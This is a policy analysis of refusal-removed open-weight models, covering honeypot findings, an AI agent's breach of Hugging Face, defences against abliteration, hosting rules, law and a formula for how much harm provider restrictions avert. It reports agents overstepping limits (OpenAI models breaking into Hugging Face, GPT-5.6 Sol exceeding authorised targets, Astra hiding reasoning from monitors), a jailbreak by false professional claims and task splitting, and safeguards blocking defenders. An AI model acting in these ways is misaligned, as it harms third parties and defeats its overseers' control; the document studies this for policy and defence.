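The table shows how often visitors asked to download or use each type of model. It leaves out requests that named no model or an obviously fake one.

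| Type of model requested | Download | Answer a single prompt | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 729 | 43,199 | 2,389 |
| Refusal-removed | 501 | 165 | 0 |
| Cloud-hosted | 282 | 9,329 | 292 |

Refusal-removed models account for a third of these downloads but only 0.3% of the single prompts. Part of the difference comes from the decoys, which advertised a list of standard models, and a visitor who wanted a quick answer would naturally choose one of those.

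The download requests may show more accurately what visitors wanted, because visitors had to name a model themselves. But all download requests came from only 45 addresses, so a few visitors could have made most of the requests for models with refusals removed.

Openly harmful prompts were rare. Elzer and colleagues counted 19, including requests for a methamphetamine recipe. Fifteen came through the chat function, where no request named a model the researchers had classed as refusal-removed. Most of the people sending these prompts were therefore either hoping another kind of model would comply or testing how it would respond.

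The researchers saw nobody use the decoys to attack a third party. Some visitors offered the model tools for reading and writing files, which suggests that they wanted to run an agent. The decoys had no language model behind them and returned prepared answers, so these visitors couldn't have done much. The study is therefore better evidence of what visitors were looking for than of what they could have done with a working server.

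### What extremists say and what they do

GNET (2026), a research network that studies extremism and technology, describes cases of extremists using AI since 2023. It cites evidence that Islamic State and Boko Haram have promoted AI for propaganda, attack planning and fixing weapons. It also reports that individuals have used chatbots to write manifestos and get operational help. This is evidence of demand for AI in general, but the chatbots may not have been local or had their refusals removed.

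There is more direct evidence of interest in unrestricted models, but only from online discussions. GNET reports that Islamic State supporters on the messaging service Rocket.Chat have discussed "dark" language models and asked for advice on using them. Those asking for advice may never have run one.

The Counter Extremism Project's *Extremist Content Online* reports that in January 2026, a user in a pro-Islamic State chatroom posted what appeared to be a conversation about a bombing with a service called Uncensored AI. The user also claimed that the paid version would give instructions for making any explosive.

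Researchers from the Counter Extremism Project asked the free version for such instructions and didn't get them. This doesn't disprove the claim, because they didn't test the paid version. But even if the claim is true, the user was paying to chat with a hosted service, not running an agent on a private computer.

A Hudson Institute essay on Islamic State and AI criticises the habit of assuming that a new technology will transform terrorism simply because it makes new tactics possible. The same caution applies to private models that need no account and seldom refuse. They would suit someone planning an attack, which is a reason to look for cases of such use, but a chatroom post doesn't show that one has happened.

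### How Hugging Face investigated an attack

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the agent gained access to internal datasets and several credentials. The company needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what had happened.

Hugging Face's staff first sent the material they were investigating to leading commercial models. The requests contained large numbers of real attack commands and pieces of malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked them. According to Hugging Face, the safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

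The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. Analysis agents using the model reconstructed the timeline, identified the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face says it used the developer's own release of GLM-5.2 and doesn't mention removing the model's refusals. That version was probably enough because GLM-5.2 refused only openly malicious hacking requests in CAISI's tests, and a request to explain a server log isn't openly malicious.

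The disclosure doesn't say whether the commercial models refused the requests or separate filters blocked them. If filters blocked them, moving to any model on the company's own servers would have been enough to avoid the filters.

The case is stronger evidence for keeping control of a model than for removing its refusals. Local use also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company's systems, an advantage that doesn't depend on refusals. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test a local model before an attack. It adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

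*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, who argued that there was no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese ones would do. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or that flag their accounts during an attack. His business depends on open models, so he has an interest in this argument, but the blocked requests were a real problem for his staff.

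Many organisations couldn't easily copy the solution. GLM-5.2 needs several data-centre processors, and a small company might not be able to set them up during an attack. A smaller model could still explain individual log entries, which takes much less planning than attacking a network.

### Do security professionals need refusals removed?

Red teams attack an organisation, with its permission, to find its weaknesses. They have a stronger case for removing refusals than Hugging Face did, because part of their job is to write working attacks. Abliteration.ai sells its edited models to red teams.

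*Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026) argues for removing only a model's refusals about security. It reports that developers of security tools can do this without weakening the model's other ethical limits. The experiments included Kimi K2, a very large open-weight model. The researchers planned to publish their code and test data but not the edited weights.

A model edited this way could help with hacking and still refuse to help make a chemical weapon. This would make a leaked copy less dangerous, but it wouldn't reduce the hacking risk, since a criminal could use the model to hack just as a red team would.

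Security professionals can also leave the weights unchanged and tell the model that the work is authorised. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined refusals that defenders encountered at a sanctioned cybersecurity competition, and found that stating the work was authorised didn't reliably reduce refusals and may have increased them.

This seems to conflict with the GTG-1002 case, in which the operators got past Claude's refusals by claiming to be security professionals. But they also divided their work so that each request looked routine. The case is known only because the deception worked for a while, and other attackers may have tried the same claim and failed. A defender in a hurry is also less likely to spend time on a convincing story.

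In *When Frontier Models Say No*, DeGrazia recommends local models for forensic work because they keep evidence private, make large amounts of data cheaper to process and avoid providers' content restrictions. DeGrazia's course on the subject includes fine-tuning models on an organisation's own data. Unlike removing refusals, fine-tuning can improve a model's work on specialised tasks, such as reading an unusual log format.

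None of this shows how many security firms use either kind of model. Abliteration.ai's customers may want an edited model for tasks they would rather not describe to a provider, and a course on fine-tuning isn't evidence of what its students do afterwards.

### Why local misuse is harder to see

Anthropic could describe GTG-1002 in detail because every request passed through its servers. In a separate analysis, Anthropic summarised what it had observed from each of 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. When someone runs a model on their own computer, no provider has such a record.

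Victims see what an agent does to their systems, but usually not which model it uses. Clark mentions a May 2026 attack in which an agent reached an internal database while its model ran somewhere Sysdig couldn't observe. Forlini describes Jadepuffer, which Sysdig called the first fully autonomous ransomware attack, but doesn't identify its model.

Hugging Face couldn't tell from thousands of recorded actions whether its attacker was a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. OpenAI later found that its own models, which fit neither description, had carried out the attack during an internal test for which the company had reduced their refusals of hacking tasks. *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026) reports that most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

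The incident shows that an agent with weakened refusals can break into a real company, but it doesn't show which models criminals choose, because no criminal chose this one. Identifying the model behind an attack can also depend heavily on its operator. If someone had run the same agent on private hardware and kept quiet, Hugging Face might still not know which model the agent used.

A count of known cases could greatly understate how often attackers use local models compared with hosted ones. Suppose investigators correctly identify the model in 50% of serious attacks that use hosted models and 1% of those that use local ones. If there were 20 hosted attacks and 100 local ones, investigators would expect to find ten hosted cases and one local case, with about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of finding no local cases. These identification rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

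The open-model cases that researchers have found are also unusual, because the operators borrowed servers that someone else was watching. An attacker with a suitable graphics processor at home doesn't need to borrow a server, and could install any refusal-removed model instead of being limited to what a stranger's server offers. Decoy servers therefore miss the people most likely to run the kind of agent that worries critics of open-weight models.

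Commercial interests also affect which cases become public. Anthropic benefits from showing that it catches misuse, and Sysdig sells protection against the kind of attack it describes. Neither company has much reason to publish a case in which an attacker tried an AI agent and gave up.

GTG-1002 and its successors did serious damage through hosted models without removing any refusals. But because some cases are missing, comparing the known ones can't establish that attackers prefer hosted models. Investigators could learn more from computers seized in criminal cases, where the model file, the agent program and its history may all still be on the disk.

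## Can developers, hosts or governments limit refusal-removed models?

Developers can act before they release a model, websites when people share edited copies, and online services each time a customer sends a request. Governments can require any of them to act. These measures can make refusal-removed models weaker, harder to find or riskier to misuse, but they can't eliminate them because nobody can recall downloaded copies. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data is the most durable measure, but it helps more against biological weapons than against hacking, where attackers have made the most documented use of agents.

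### Training that makes refusals harder to remove

Developers can try to train models that still refuse after someone erases the refusal direction, and Young reviews several attempts. Yu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to withstand the erasure, which cut the attack's success rate from 53% to 10%. Xie and colleagues erased the direction at random during training so that the model learned to rebuild its refusals, which cut attack success by about 95%. Abu Shairah and colleagues trained models on extended refusals, which spread the refusal signal over many tokens. Erasing the direction then lowered refusal by at most 10%, compared with 70% to 80% in ordinary models.

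Another approach is to mislead people who try to remove a model's refusals. Muhamed and colleagues plant decoy directions, so that a tool searching for the refusal direction finds the wrong one. This cut the success rate of a Heretic attack on Llama 3 8B from 88.7% to 18%. Russinovich assumes that people will remove the refusals, and makes the edited model give false answers to most hazardous questions. That would hinder a poisoner, but a red team that edited the model for authorised work could also get wrong answers without knowing it.

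Most of these defences target tools that first estimate a refusal direction. Arbitrary-Rank Ablation, now the default method in Heretic, doesn't estimate one. Young warns that the defences may become less useful as editors move to methods like it. Young also compared old and new releases and found no general trend towards models that are harder to edit.

### Do tamper-resistant models hold up?

Other defences try to preserve a model's refusals when someone trains it further to remove them. TAR repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model on harmful answers, then adjusts the weights so that the model still refuses afterwards. SEAM tries to make such fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities.

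*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2026) tested both defences against abliteration, which neither was designed to stop. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B before and after abliteration, on three test sets. The last column gives the model's score before abliteration on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge.

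| Defence | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 → 85 | 5 → 97 | 7 → 97 | 68.0 |
| SEAM | 2 → 73 | 0 → 96 | 1 → 93 | 63.0 |
| TAR | 5 → 26 | 4 → 62 | 29 → 33 | 47.4 |

SEAM gave little protection. TAR gave much more, but it lowered the MMLU score by more than 20 points, a loss few developers would accept. It also made the unedited model answer 29% of HarmBench requests, compared with 7% for the undefended model. Some of TAR's apparent resistance may come from the model being weaker, because the automatic judge is less likely to recognise a weaker model's answers as harmful.

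Young quotes worse results from the same paper, in which abliteration succeeded 79% to 98% of the time on defended models and 99% of the time on an undefended one. Those figures come from a separate experiment that compared five defences on the same Llama model, using only BeaverTails. TAR appears to have failed 83% of the time in that experiment, compared with 26% in the table. The undefended model's rate was also higher, at 99% rather than 85%, so the two experiments probably used different settings. The 79% to 98% range is therefore a poor summary of how well these defences work in general. Kuo and colleagues report success rates of 16% to 96% against defended models across all their main tests.

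The scoring also counted a request as answered if any one of many edited versions answered it (96 versions, according to Young). A determined attacker can try many versions, but someone who downloads one edited model will probably find it less compliant than these figures suggest.

Kuo and colleagues then trained models to withstand abliteration directly. On the Llama model, this lowered the attack's success rate from 99% to 65% but did nothing against fine-tuning, which still succeeded about 77% of the time. Adding TAR lowered fine-tuning's success rate to 43% and left abliteration's at 67%. The new training also made a small Gemma model refuse 11% of the harmless test requests, none of which it had refused before.

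No defence in the study restored an attacked model to the refusal level of an unattacked one. Young cites work by Qi and colleagues showing that small changes to an attack can overturn claims of durability, so even the better results may not last.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Abliteration can make a model give answers that refusal training suppressed, but not answers it never learned. An attacker would have to teach the model the missing material, which means finding suitable texts and knowing which are accurate.

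*Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents filtering training data as a tamper-resistant safeguard for open-weight models. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call such filtering the safeguard currently hardest to remove after release. The main alternative is unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. In their 2025 safety update, Bengio and colleagues write that attackers can reverse unlearning by fine-tuning a model on fewer than 100 examples.

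According to the 2025 update, filtering training data seems better at preventing complex harms, such as help with developing weapons, than simple ones, such as offensive text. A plausible reason is that developing a weapon requires many specific facts, while a model can compose an insult from words it needs for other tasks. The update also warns that training datasets are so large that developers can't be sure of finding all the harmful material.

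An agent that searches for the missing material still has to judge whether a document is accurate and work out any steps the author left out. Filtering therefore protects best when the important details are hard to find online or take expertise to apply.

Filtering offers much less protection against hacking, because a model that can find and fix a flaw in a program has most of what it needs to exploit one. The 2025 update similarly points out that coding is among the most valuable things a model does and is also useful for attacks. A developer could filter out collections of malware, but removing the underlying skill would also make the model bad at ordinary programming.

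Leaving dangerous virology out of a model's training data makes the model less useful to a vaccine laboratory, which can't restore the knowledge by changing a setting. The developer has to decide what to leave out before the most expensive part of training, so correcting a mistake later could be costly.

### What Hugging Face forbids and what it removes

The website that hosts an edited model can take it down, and Hugging Face can also suspend accounts. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, reproduces part of Hugging Face's May 2026 policy in *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. The clause forbids content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". An August copy, summarised in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, also requires people to take steps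 before uploading a model to minimise the risk that others could use it to make child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material.

The rule on malicious code is hard to apply to refusal-removed models. Such a model may write malware on request, but it will also do harmless tasks such as summarising a contract, and its publisher may not have had malware in mind. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Heretic's creator, Weidmann, says that removing refusals only turns a model into "an answering machine".

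In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down an edited GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber work. Stokel-Walker found that the same publisher still had other edited models on the site, including another version of GLM-5.3 that users must accept conditions to download. A different publisher's version was billed as built for offensive hacking, and its creators claimed that it had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

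If Hugging Face removed only models that advertise an illegal purpose, publishers could get around the rule by changing the description. A rule against all refusal-removed models would be easier to apply but would affect many more people. More than 6,500 models on the site carried a relevant tag in July 2026. They include models that researchers share so that others can check their work, as Young did with most of the edited models in the 2026 comparison. Andrew Arditi, whose research led to abliteration, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about the question.

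Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, argues for taking these models down. He accepts that determined criminals could strip out safeguards themselves, but says that is different from offering the finished model to everyone. A takedown can deter someone who would download a model but wouldn't learn to edit one. Heretic has weakened this argument by making editing easy, though users still need enough hardware to run it.

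Hugging Face's record on sexual deepfakes suggests that a clearer rule wouldn't be enough without enforcement. Its policy forbids sexual content made without consent, but Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found in June 2026 that the site still hosted tools for making such images of politicians and celebrities. The company had removed some similar tools after earlier press investigations, but most of the users identified in those reports still appeared to have accounts. Because these tools make images, the case is evidence of how Hugging Face enforces its rules, not of how dangerous language models are.

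A host can also make a model harder to use without deleting it. In 2022, a model trained on posts from the forum 4chan caused an outcry. Hugging Face's chief executive offered to keep hosting it if its author added warnings and turned off the features that let people try and deploy it with one click. Such a step would deter casual users without much hindering researchers, who can download the files anyway.

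GitHub puts more weight on how people use dangerous material. Its *Active Malware or Exploits* policy allows material with both harmful and legitimate uses, including research on malware, because it benefits the security community. In rare cases of very widespread abuse, GitHub may restrict a particular copy to disrupt an attack in progress. This approach protects research, but it would do little about models people run privately, because the host would seldom learn of the abuse.

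### Acting against the largest redistributors

Hugging Face could focus on the few accounts that make most of the compressed copies. 10a Labs calls compression the narrowest point in the supply chain.

One large account, Triangle104, has disappeared since the census. It had published 936 compressed copies, choosing models whose names or descriptions contained words associated with uncensoring. 10a Labs doesn't say who removed the account or why. It says the models persist as copies elsewhere, but doesn't say how many. Other accounts could also compress the same originals.

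Removing a large account could also delete many ordinary models. The third-largest redistributor made more than 26,000 models, of which 364 were copies of uncensored models. Closing that account would remove about 70 other models for each uncensored one. Deleting individual files would be more precise, but someone would have to check the files, and the account's automated process could recreate the deleted ones.

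Users may also move banned models to another site. In 2025, under pressure from payment companies, the image-model site Civitai banned models that imitate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users downloaded the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face in an organised effort to preserve them. Users had time to do this because Civitai announced the ban beforehand. A sudden takedown might leave fewer copies, but a researcher whose model was removed by mistake would have no chance to object first.

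Acting on redistributors would probably slow the spread of new models more than it would reduce access to popular ones. It would also need the cooperation of Ollama, whose library supplies models to many of the applications that use uncensored ones.

### Identity checks and filters for hosted models

Services such as Abliteration.ai have an operator who can impose limits, and they serve people whose own computers can't run the largest edited models.

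SC Media reports that a co-founder, Devon, wants the service to help defenders "move as fast as possible" by reproducing what attackers do. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compares abliterated models to "sociopaths" and predicts that people will use them to cause harm. Both could be right about different customers, but operators who don't know who their customers are can't tell the defenders from those who intend harm.

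Identity checks and classifiers are more useful together than alone. An identity check would let the company refuse anonymous customers and give investigators a name after an attack, but it wouldn't stop a verified customer from asking for malware. Criminals can also use stolen accounts, as some of the ShinyHunters attackers did with hosted models. A classifier can block a request whoever sends it, but without identity checks a blocked user can open another account and reword the request.

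Limits on refusal-removed models could be narrower than the restrictions on mainstream products. A service for security professionals could verify that a customer works for a security firm, allow hacking requests and block those about pathogens. Abliteration.ai already says its models won't write some kinds of material, and SC Media reports that it is also working on preventing violence, so it accepts that it can run its business with some limits.

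Such filters can be rare when they are optional. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* describes an audit of Spaces, a Hugging Face feature that lets people run models on the company's servers. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, found that only 3% of the Spaces it audited checked the model's output. The audit covered image tools, but developers who host language models can also choose whether to filter output.

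The main drawback of verifying customers and recording their requests is the loss of privacy. A security firm's requests may contain a client's unpatched flaws or stolen passwords, and a provider that records them creates another target for thieves. A journalist, or a patient with an embarrassing question, may also have a good reason to stay anonymous. The provider could reduce the risk by verifying customers without keeping their conversations, but then it would have less evidence to offer after a crime. Customers who object to any checks can still rent processors and run the model themselves, though this takes more skill and money.

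### What the law requires

EU law puts most of its duties on the original developer. Under the AI Act, adopted in 2024, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy. The Act exempts many open-weight developers from some further documentation, but not those whose models pose what it calls systemic risk. It presumes this risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of systemic-risk models must also test them, including against deliberate attacks, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

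These duties usually don't apply to someone who edits a model. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a person who modifies a model counts as a new provider only if the change takes more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Abliteration takes a tiny fraction of that. A threshold low enough to cover abliteration would also cover almost everyone who adapts a model for harmless reasons.

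The EU's Digital Services Act requires websites that host other people's content to let users report illegal material, but not to inspect every upload. Neither Act makes a model illegal merely because it rarely refuses.

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but it doesn't stop them from releasing weights. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who break into computers.

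Lawmakers have gone further on sexual deepfakes. Transformer reported in June 2026 that neither the US nor the UK had yet banned the distribution of tools for making them, although the UK had passed a law that was not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reported in July that new EU bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material would apply from 2 December 2026. Legislators can define these harms by what a tool produces, which would be harder for hacking because the same code can test a network or break into it.

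National governments also have limited power over developers abroad. In the 10a Labs census, 38% of the repositories were based on Chinese models, as were close to half of new uploads since mid-2025. A US or European government can still regulate websites and paid services that operate in its territory. To enforce a ban on possession, it would have to search the computers of people who mostly use these models for fiction, private conversation or research.

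## Do these agents make first-party restrictions pointless?

Nobody can withdraw the refusal-removed models already in circulation, so a person turned away by a hosted service can use one of them instead. This weakens first-party restrictions, the limits that AI companies place on their own services. But a restriction becomes pointless only if everyone it stops switches to a substitute that is just as good. That is nearly true for writing a threatening email but not yet for running a long hacking operation, though the gap between the hosted service and its substitutes may last only months.

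### The substitution argument

The case against restrictions has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person blocked by a hosted service can switch to an open-weight model with its refusals removed.
2. The substitute is good enough for what the person wants to do.
3. Therefore the block prevents nothing.

The first premise is that people can switch, but the conclusion follows only if they do. "Good enough" is also too weak, because a substitute can be good enough to cause some harm and still cause less than the first-party model would without restrictions. Finally, the argument works only if restrictions do nothing except stop malicious users.

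Few people defend the whole argument, but parts of it are common. David Sacks, for example, objects to restricting American models when Chinese ones will do the same tasks. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, said on CNBC in September 2026 that powerful models that help find and exploit security flaws already circulate, and that slowing down the next ones wouldn't change that, according to Clubic's *Pour le PDG de CrowdStrike, il est déjà trop tard pour ralentir*. He was replying to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had called for slower development of the most advanced models. Kurtz still wants AI companies to secure their models, so he doesn't accept the argument's conclusion.

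### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing such claims by marginal risk, the harm that open models add beyond what people could already do with older technology, closed models or another relevant alternative. For example, an open model that repeats biological facts from Wikipedia adds little risk, however alarming its answers look.

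Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat and who would carry it out, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how defences could adapt, and states the remaining assumptions. Six of the seven earlier studies they checked were incomplete by this standard.

They also judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for security flaws, because attackers already had free tools for this and defenders could run the same searches. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models let non-experts make them on a phone or laptop and there was already documented harm. The judgement about security flaws dates from February 2024, when open models were much weaker at hacking. They also assumed, in making it, that defenders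 would keep better access to the best tools.

Kapoor and colleagues asked what open models add when alternatives exist. A critic of restrictions can apply the same reasoning to closed models and ask what a block prevents when open models are available.

### How much harm does a block prevent?

Take all the harm that people would do with a hosted model if it had no restrictions, and call that amount 1. Let a be the share of misuse that the restriction blocks, s the share of blocked users who switch, and r the harm the substitute enables relative to the restricted model. Two kinds of harm remain. One is the misuse that the restriction misses, 1 − a, and the other is the harm from people who switch, a × s × r. Subtracting both from 1 gives:

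share of harm averted = a(1 − s r)

As an invented example, suppose a company blocks 80% of misuse (a = 0.8), half of the blocked users switch (s = 0.5), and the substitute enables 40% as much harm (r = 0.4). The restriction then averts 0.8 × (1 − 0.2) = 64% of the harm. If everyone switches, it still averts 48%. Assuming neither s nor r can exceed 1, a restriction that blocks any misuse averts some harm unless both equal 1.

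In the first example, 36% of the harm remains: 20 points from misuse the company never blocked and 16 from users switching to open models. The share of harm averted would rise to 80% if either the company caught all misuse or every open model disappeared.

In their 2025 safety update, Bengio and colleagues reported that sophisticated attackers could get past hosted safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. If each attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have about a 7% chance. A service that bans an account after one or two failed attempts would therefore block many more attacks than one that allows unlimited retries.

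Because the formula measures harm, s should weight users by the harm they would do. Suppose half of the blocked users switch, as before, but this half would have done 90% of the harm. Then s is 0.9, and the share averted falls from 64% to 51%. If their skill also lets them get more out of the substitute, raising r to 0.8, the share averted falls to 22%. The law firm Mishcon de Reya raises a similar concern about Anthropic's policy proposals, warning that restricting access won't keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated actors.

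### Four kinds of misuse

Nobody has measured s or r for any kind of misuse. The table gives rough judgements based on how open models perform and what they take to run.

| Misuse | How easily could a blocked user switch? | How good is the substitute? |
|---|---|---|
| Routine text, such as a phishing email | Very easily; a laptop is enough | About as good |
| Ordinary coding, such as a short malicious script | Easily | Nearly as good for short programs, worse for large ones |
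| Long cyber operations | With difficulty, unless the user has money or skill | Clearly worse, but improving |
| Biological weapons work | Easily for questions and answers | About as good on exam questions, unknown for practical help |

For routine text, r is close to 1, so a block helps only if some people don't switch. With a = 0.8 and s = 0.9, the block averts 8% of the harm. Other defences matter more here. Kapoor and colleagues point out that email filters can catch a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it.

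A hosted chatbot's refusals may still help people who aren't looking for an unrestricted model. Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher, told NPR that he worries about chatbots encouraging a user's violent plans, especially if the user has no other social connection. Some edited models he had seen responded cheerfully to the idea of building a bomb. A lonely person who confides in a mainstream chatbot may never look for such a model.

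With ordinary coding, a provider may struggle to block misuse. Kapoor and colleagues note that searching for security flaws isn't necessarily misuse, so the provider has to tell good reasons from bad ones for the same request. If it can't, a is low and the restriction would avert little even without open models. Open models are also good at writing short programs, and GLM-5.2's weakness at rewriting whole programs matters little for a short script.

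In long cyber operations, a modest difference in ability can decide whether an attack does any damage. An attacker that gets stuck partway, as GLM-5.2 did in AISI's simulated company network, may steal nothing, so r could be lower than a comparison of test scores suggests. But r could also rise suddenly if a new model completes the step where the old one got stuck.

Biological work is the hardest to judge. GLM-5.2's strong science scores would put r near 1 if knowledge were the main obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. They add that finding information may not be the main barrier. Models have improved since those studies. In the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues write that models have overtaken PhD-level experts on some tests of abilities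 relevant to biochemical misuse, and that people can consistently get around the safeguards. Those tests don't measure whether a model could guide a novice through laboratory work.

The formula gives a share of the harm, which can be misleading when the kinds of harm differ so much in size. Averting 10% of the expected deaths from engineered pandemics could be worth far more than averting 90% of the losses from phishing.

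### GPT-6 Astra and a gap that lasts months

Open-weight models lag behind closed ones, so a company can restrict a new ability before people can download an equivalent. OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra depend on this lag.

OpenAI rates Astra as its first model at the Critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that a model at this level, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws and develop new attacks on many well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction. The public version helps with defensive tasks such as checking code for flaws but won't create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Fortune (2026) reports that the small group of testers with the full cyber functions includes the US government and some companies in the trusted-access programme that OpenAI declined to name.

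Android Central reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test of browser attacks, while GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% when CAISI tested it. The scores are only a rough guide to r, because they come from separate tests and GLM-5.3 has since replaced GLM-5.2. Still, they suggest that someone who was denied Astra's full functions had no equal substitute in September.

Open models would catch up with Astra between January and April 2027 if they lag it by the 4 to 7 months that AISI measured for earlier models. The Singapore Consensus gives a wider range of 3 to 12 months, or December 2026 to September 2027. Catching up could take longer than these estimates, because Astra may be a bigger jump than the models they were based on.

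Suppose that OpenAI blocks 80% of misuse, that everyone it blocks switches to an open model, and that r rises steadily from 0.25 to 1 over six months. The share of harm averted then falls from 60% to zero, averaging 30% over that period. After that, the restriction no longer prevents harm by people willing to switch.

The lasting benefit of restrictions depends on what defenders do in the meantime. If a trusted tester finds a flaw and everyone installs the fix before an open model can exploit it, the attack never works, but if nobody fixes it, the restriction only delays the attack. In May 2026, security researchers told NPR that companies using closed models to find and patch flaws might still have an advantage over attackers using open ones. However, people still have to fix the flaws that models find, and according to the Singapore Consensus, new models have abruptly increased the number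 of real flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%.

A delay of a few months helps less in biology. According to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*, Amodei worries that capable models could quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons, while defences would take several years even in the best case. If so, open models could become dangerous long before the defences were ready. Restrictions on hosted models would give some delay, but much more would depend on what developers released as open weights.

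### Hosted services reduce the effort of switching

Someone who wants to replace a hosted agent has to find an edited model, run it and connect it to tools. Some people will give up, but help is easy to find. In an exchange that NPR reported from research by the security company Alice, a user on a cybercrime forum asked how to get around an AI model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another recommended Heretic. The exchange doesn't show whether the first user followed the advice.

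Until recently, the better substitutes were harder to run, so an attacker without much money or skill could easily switch only to a much weaker agent. Services such as Abliteration.ai remove this obstacle by hosting a large model edited to remove refusals. One such service could weaken first-party restrictions more than thousands of small models on Hugging Face do.

Identity checks and filters on these services would restore some of the obstacles, so fewer people could switch to a capable agent without running their own hardware.

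### Provider logs

Even when a hosted model complies with a harmful request, the provider has a record of it. Amodei argues that AI companies know from their usage data that people already attempt cyber and biological misuse with closed models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. Such records let Anthropic trace GTG-1002's activity and warn organisations the group had targeted, which it could not have done by blocking requests alone.

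But an attacker who moves to private hardware no longer appears in these records. A provider that blocks too readily may therefore drive away the people it most needs to watch, and the skilled ones can leave first. The skilled groups that Anthropic had caught by August 2026 were still using its models, but any that had left would be much harder to detect.

### Restrictions on the agent itself

Some restrictions protect people from an agent's own mistakes. OpenAI designed its additional safeguards for Astra to stop both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

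After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. Fast Company Middle East reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48.2% of cases without its production safeguards, while Astra never did. The substitution argument doesn't apply to keeping agents within their limits, because a business that wants this has no reason to look for an agent that exceeds them.

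The result comes from OpenAI itself, and a score of zero on one test doesn't rule out other failures. Android Central reports that Astra can hide its reasoning from internal monitors. In *George Kurtz's 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026* (Alspach, 2026), Kurtz argues that the Hugging Face incident did limited damage only because the agents had a limited goal, and that security tools didn't stop them. He wants companies to monitor agents as they act and stop them if they go too far. A company can do this on its own systems whether the agent's model is hosted or local.

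### What blocks cost defenders

The same safeguards can hinder legitimate work. Axios reports that OpenAI warned of this with Astra. The Indian Express reports that security researchers complain that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are too restrictive for defensive work and investigations.

The formula can include this cost. Let d be the harm that blocked defenders would otherwise have prevented, measured on the same scale as the harm from misuse. The net benefit is then:

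a(1 − s r) − d

In the first example, the restriction does more good than harm unless d is above 0.64. But if everyone switches and the substitute is 90% as harmful, the restriction averts only 8% of the harm, and a much smaller loss to defenders would outweigh that benefit. A restriction that was sensible when a company introduced it can come to do more harm than good as open models improve.

Defenders can also switch to open models, as Hugging Face did, which reduces d. Sherman (2026) points out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that an American ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the models that had blocked its work. Open models make restrictions less effective against attackers, but they also reduce the harm mistaken blocks do to defenders who have the hardware and skill to run these models.

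### Where the parties disagree

Most of the public dispute is about restricting open models, a separate question from whether AI companies should restrict their own products. In July 2026, a group of technology companies published an open letter against prohibiting open weights, and more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August. In Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which reproduces the letter, the signatories accept that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use and that open models let more people find and fix flaws.

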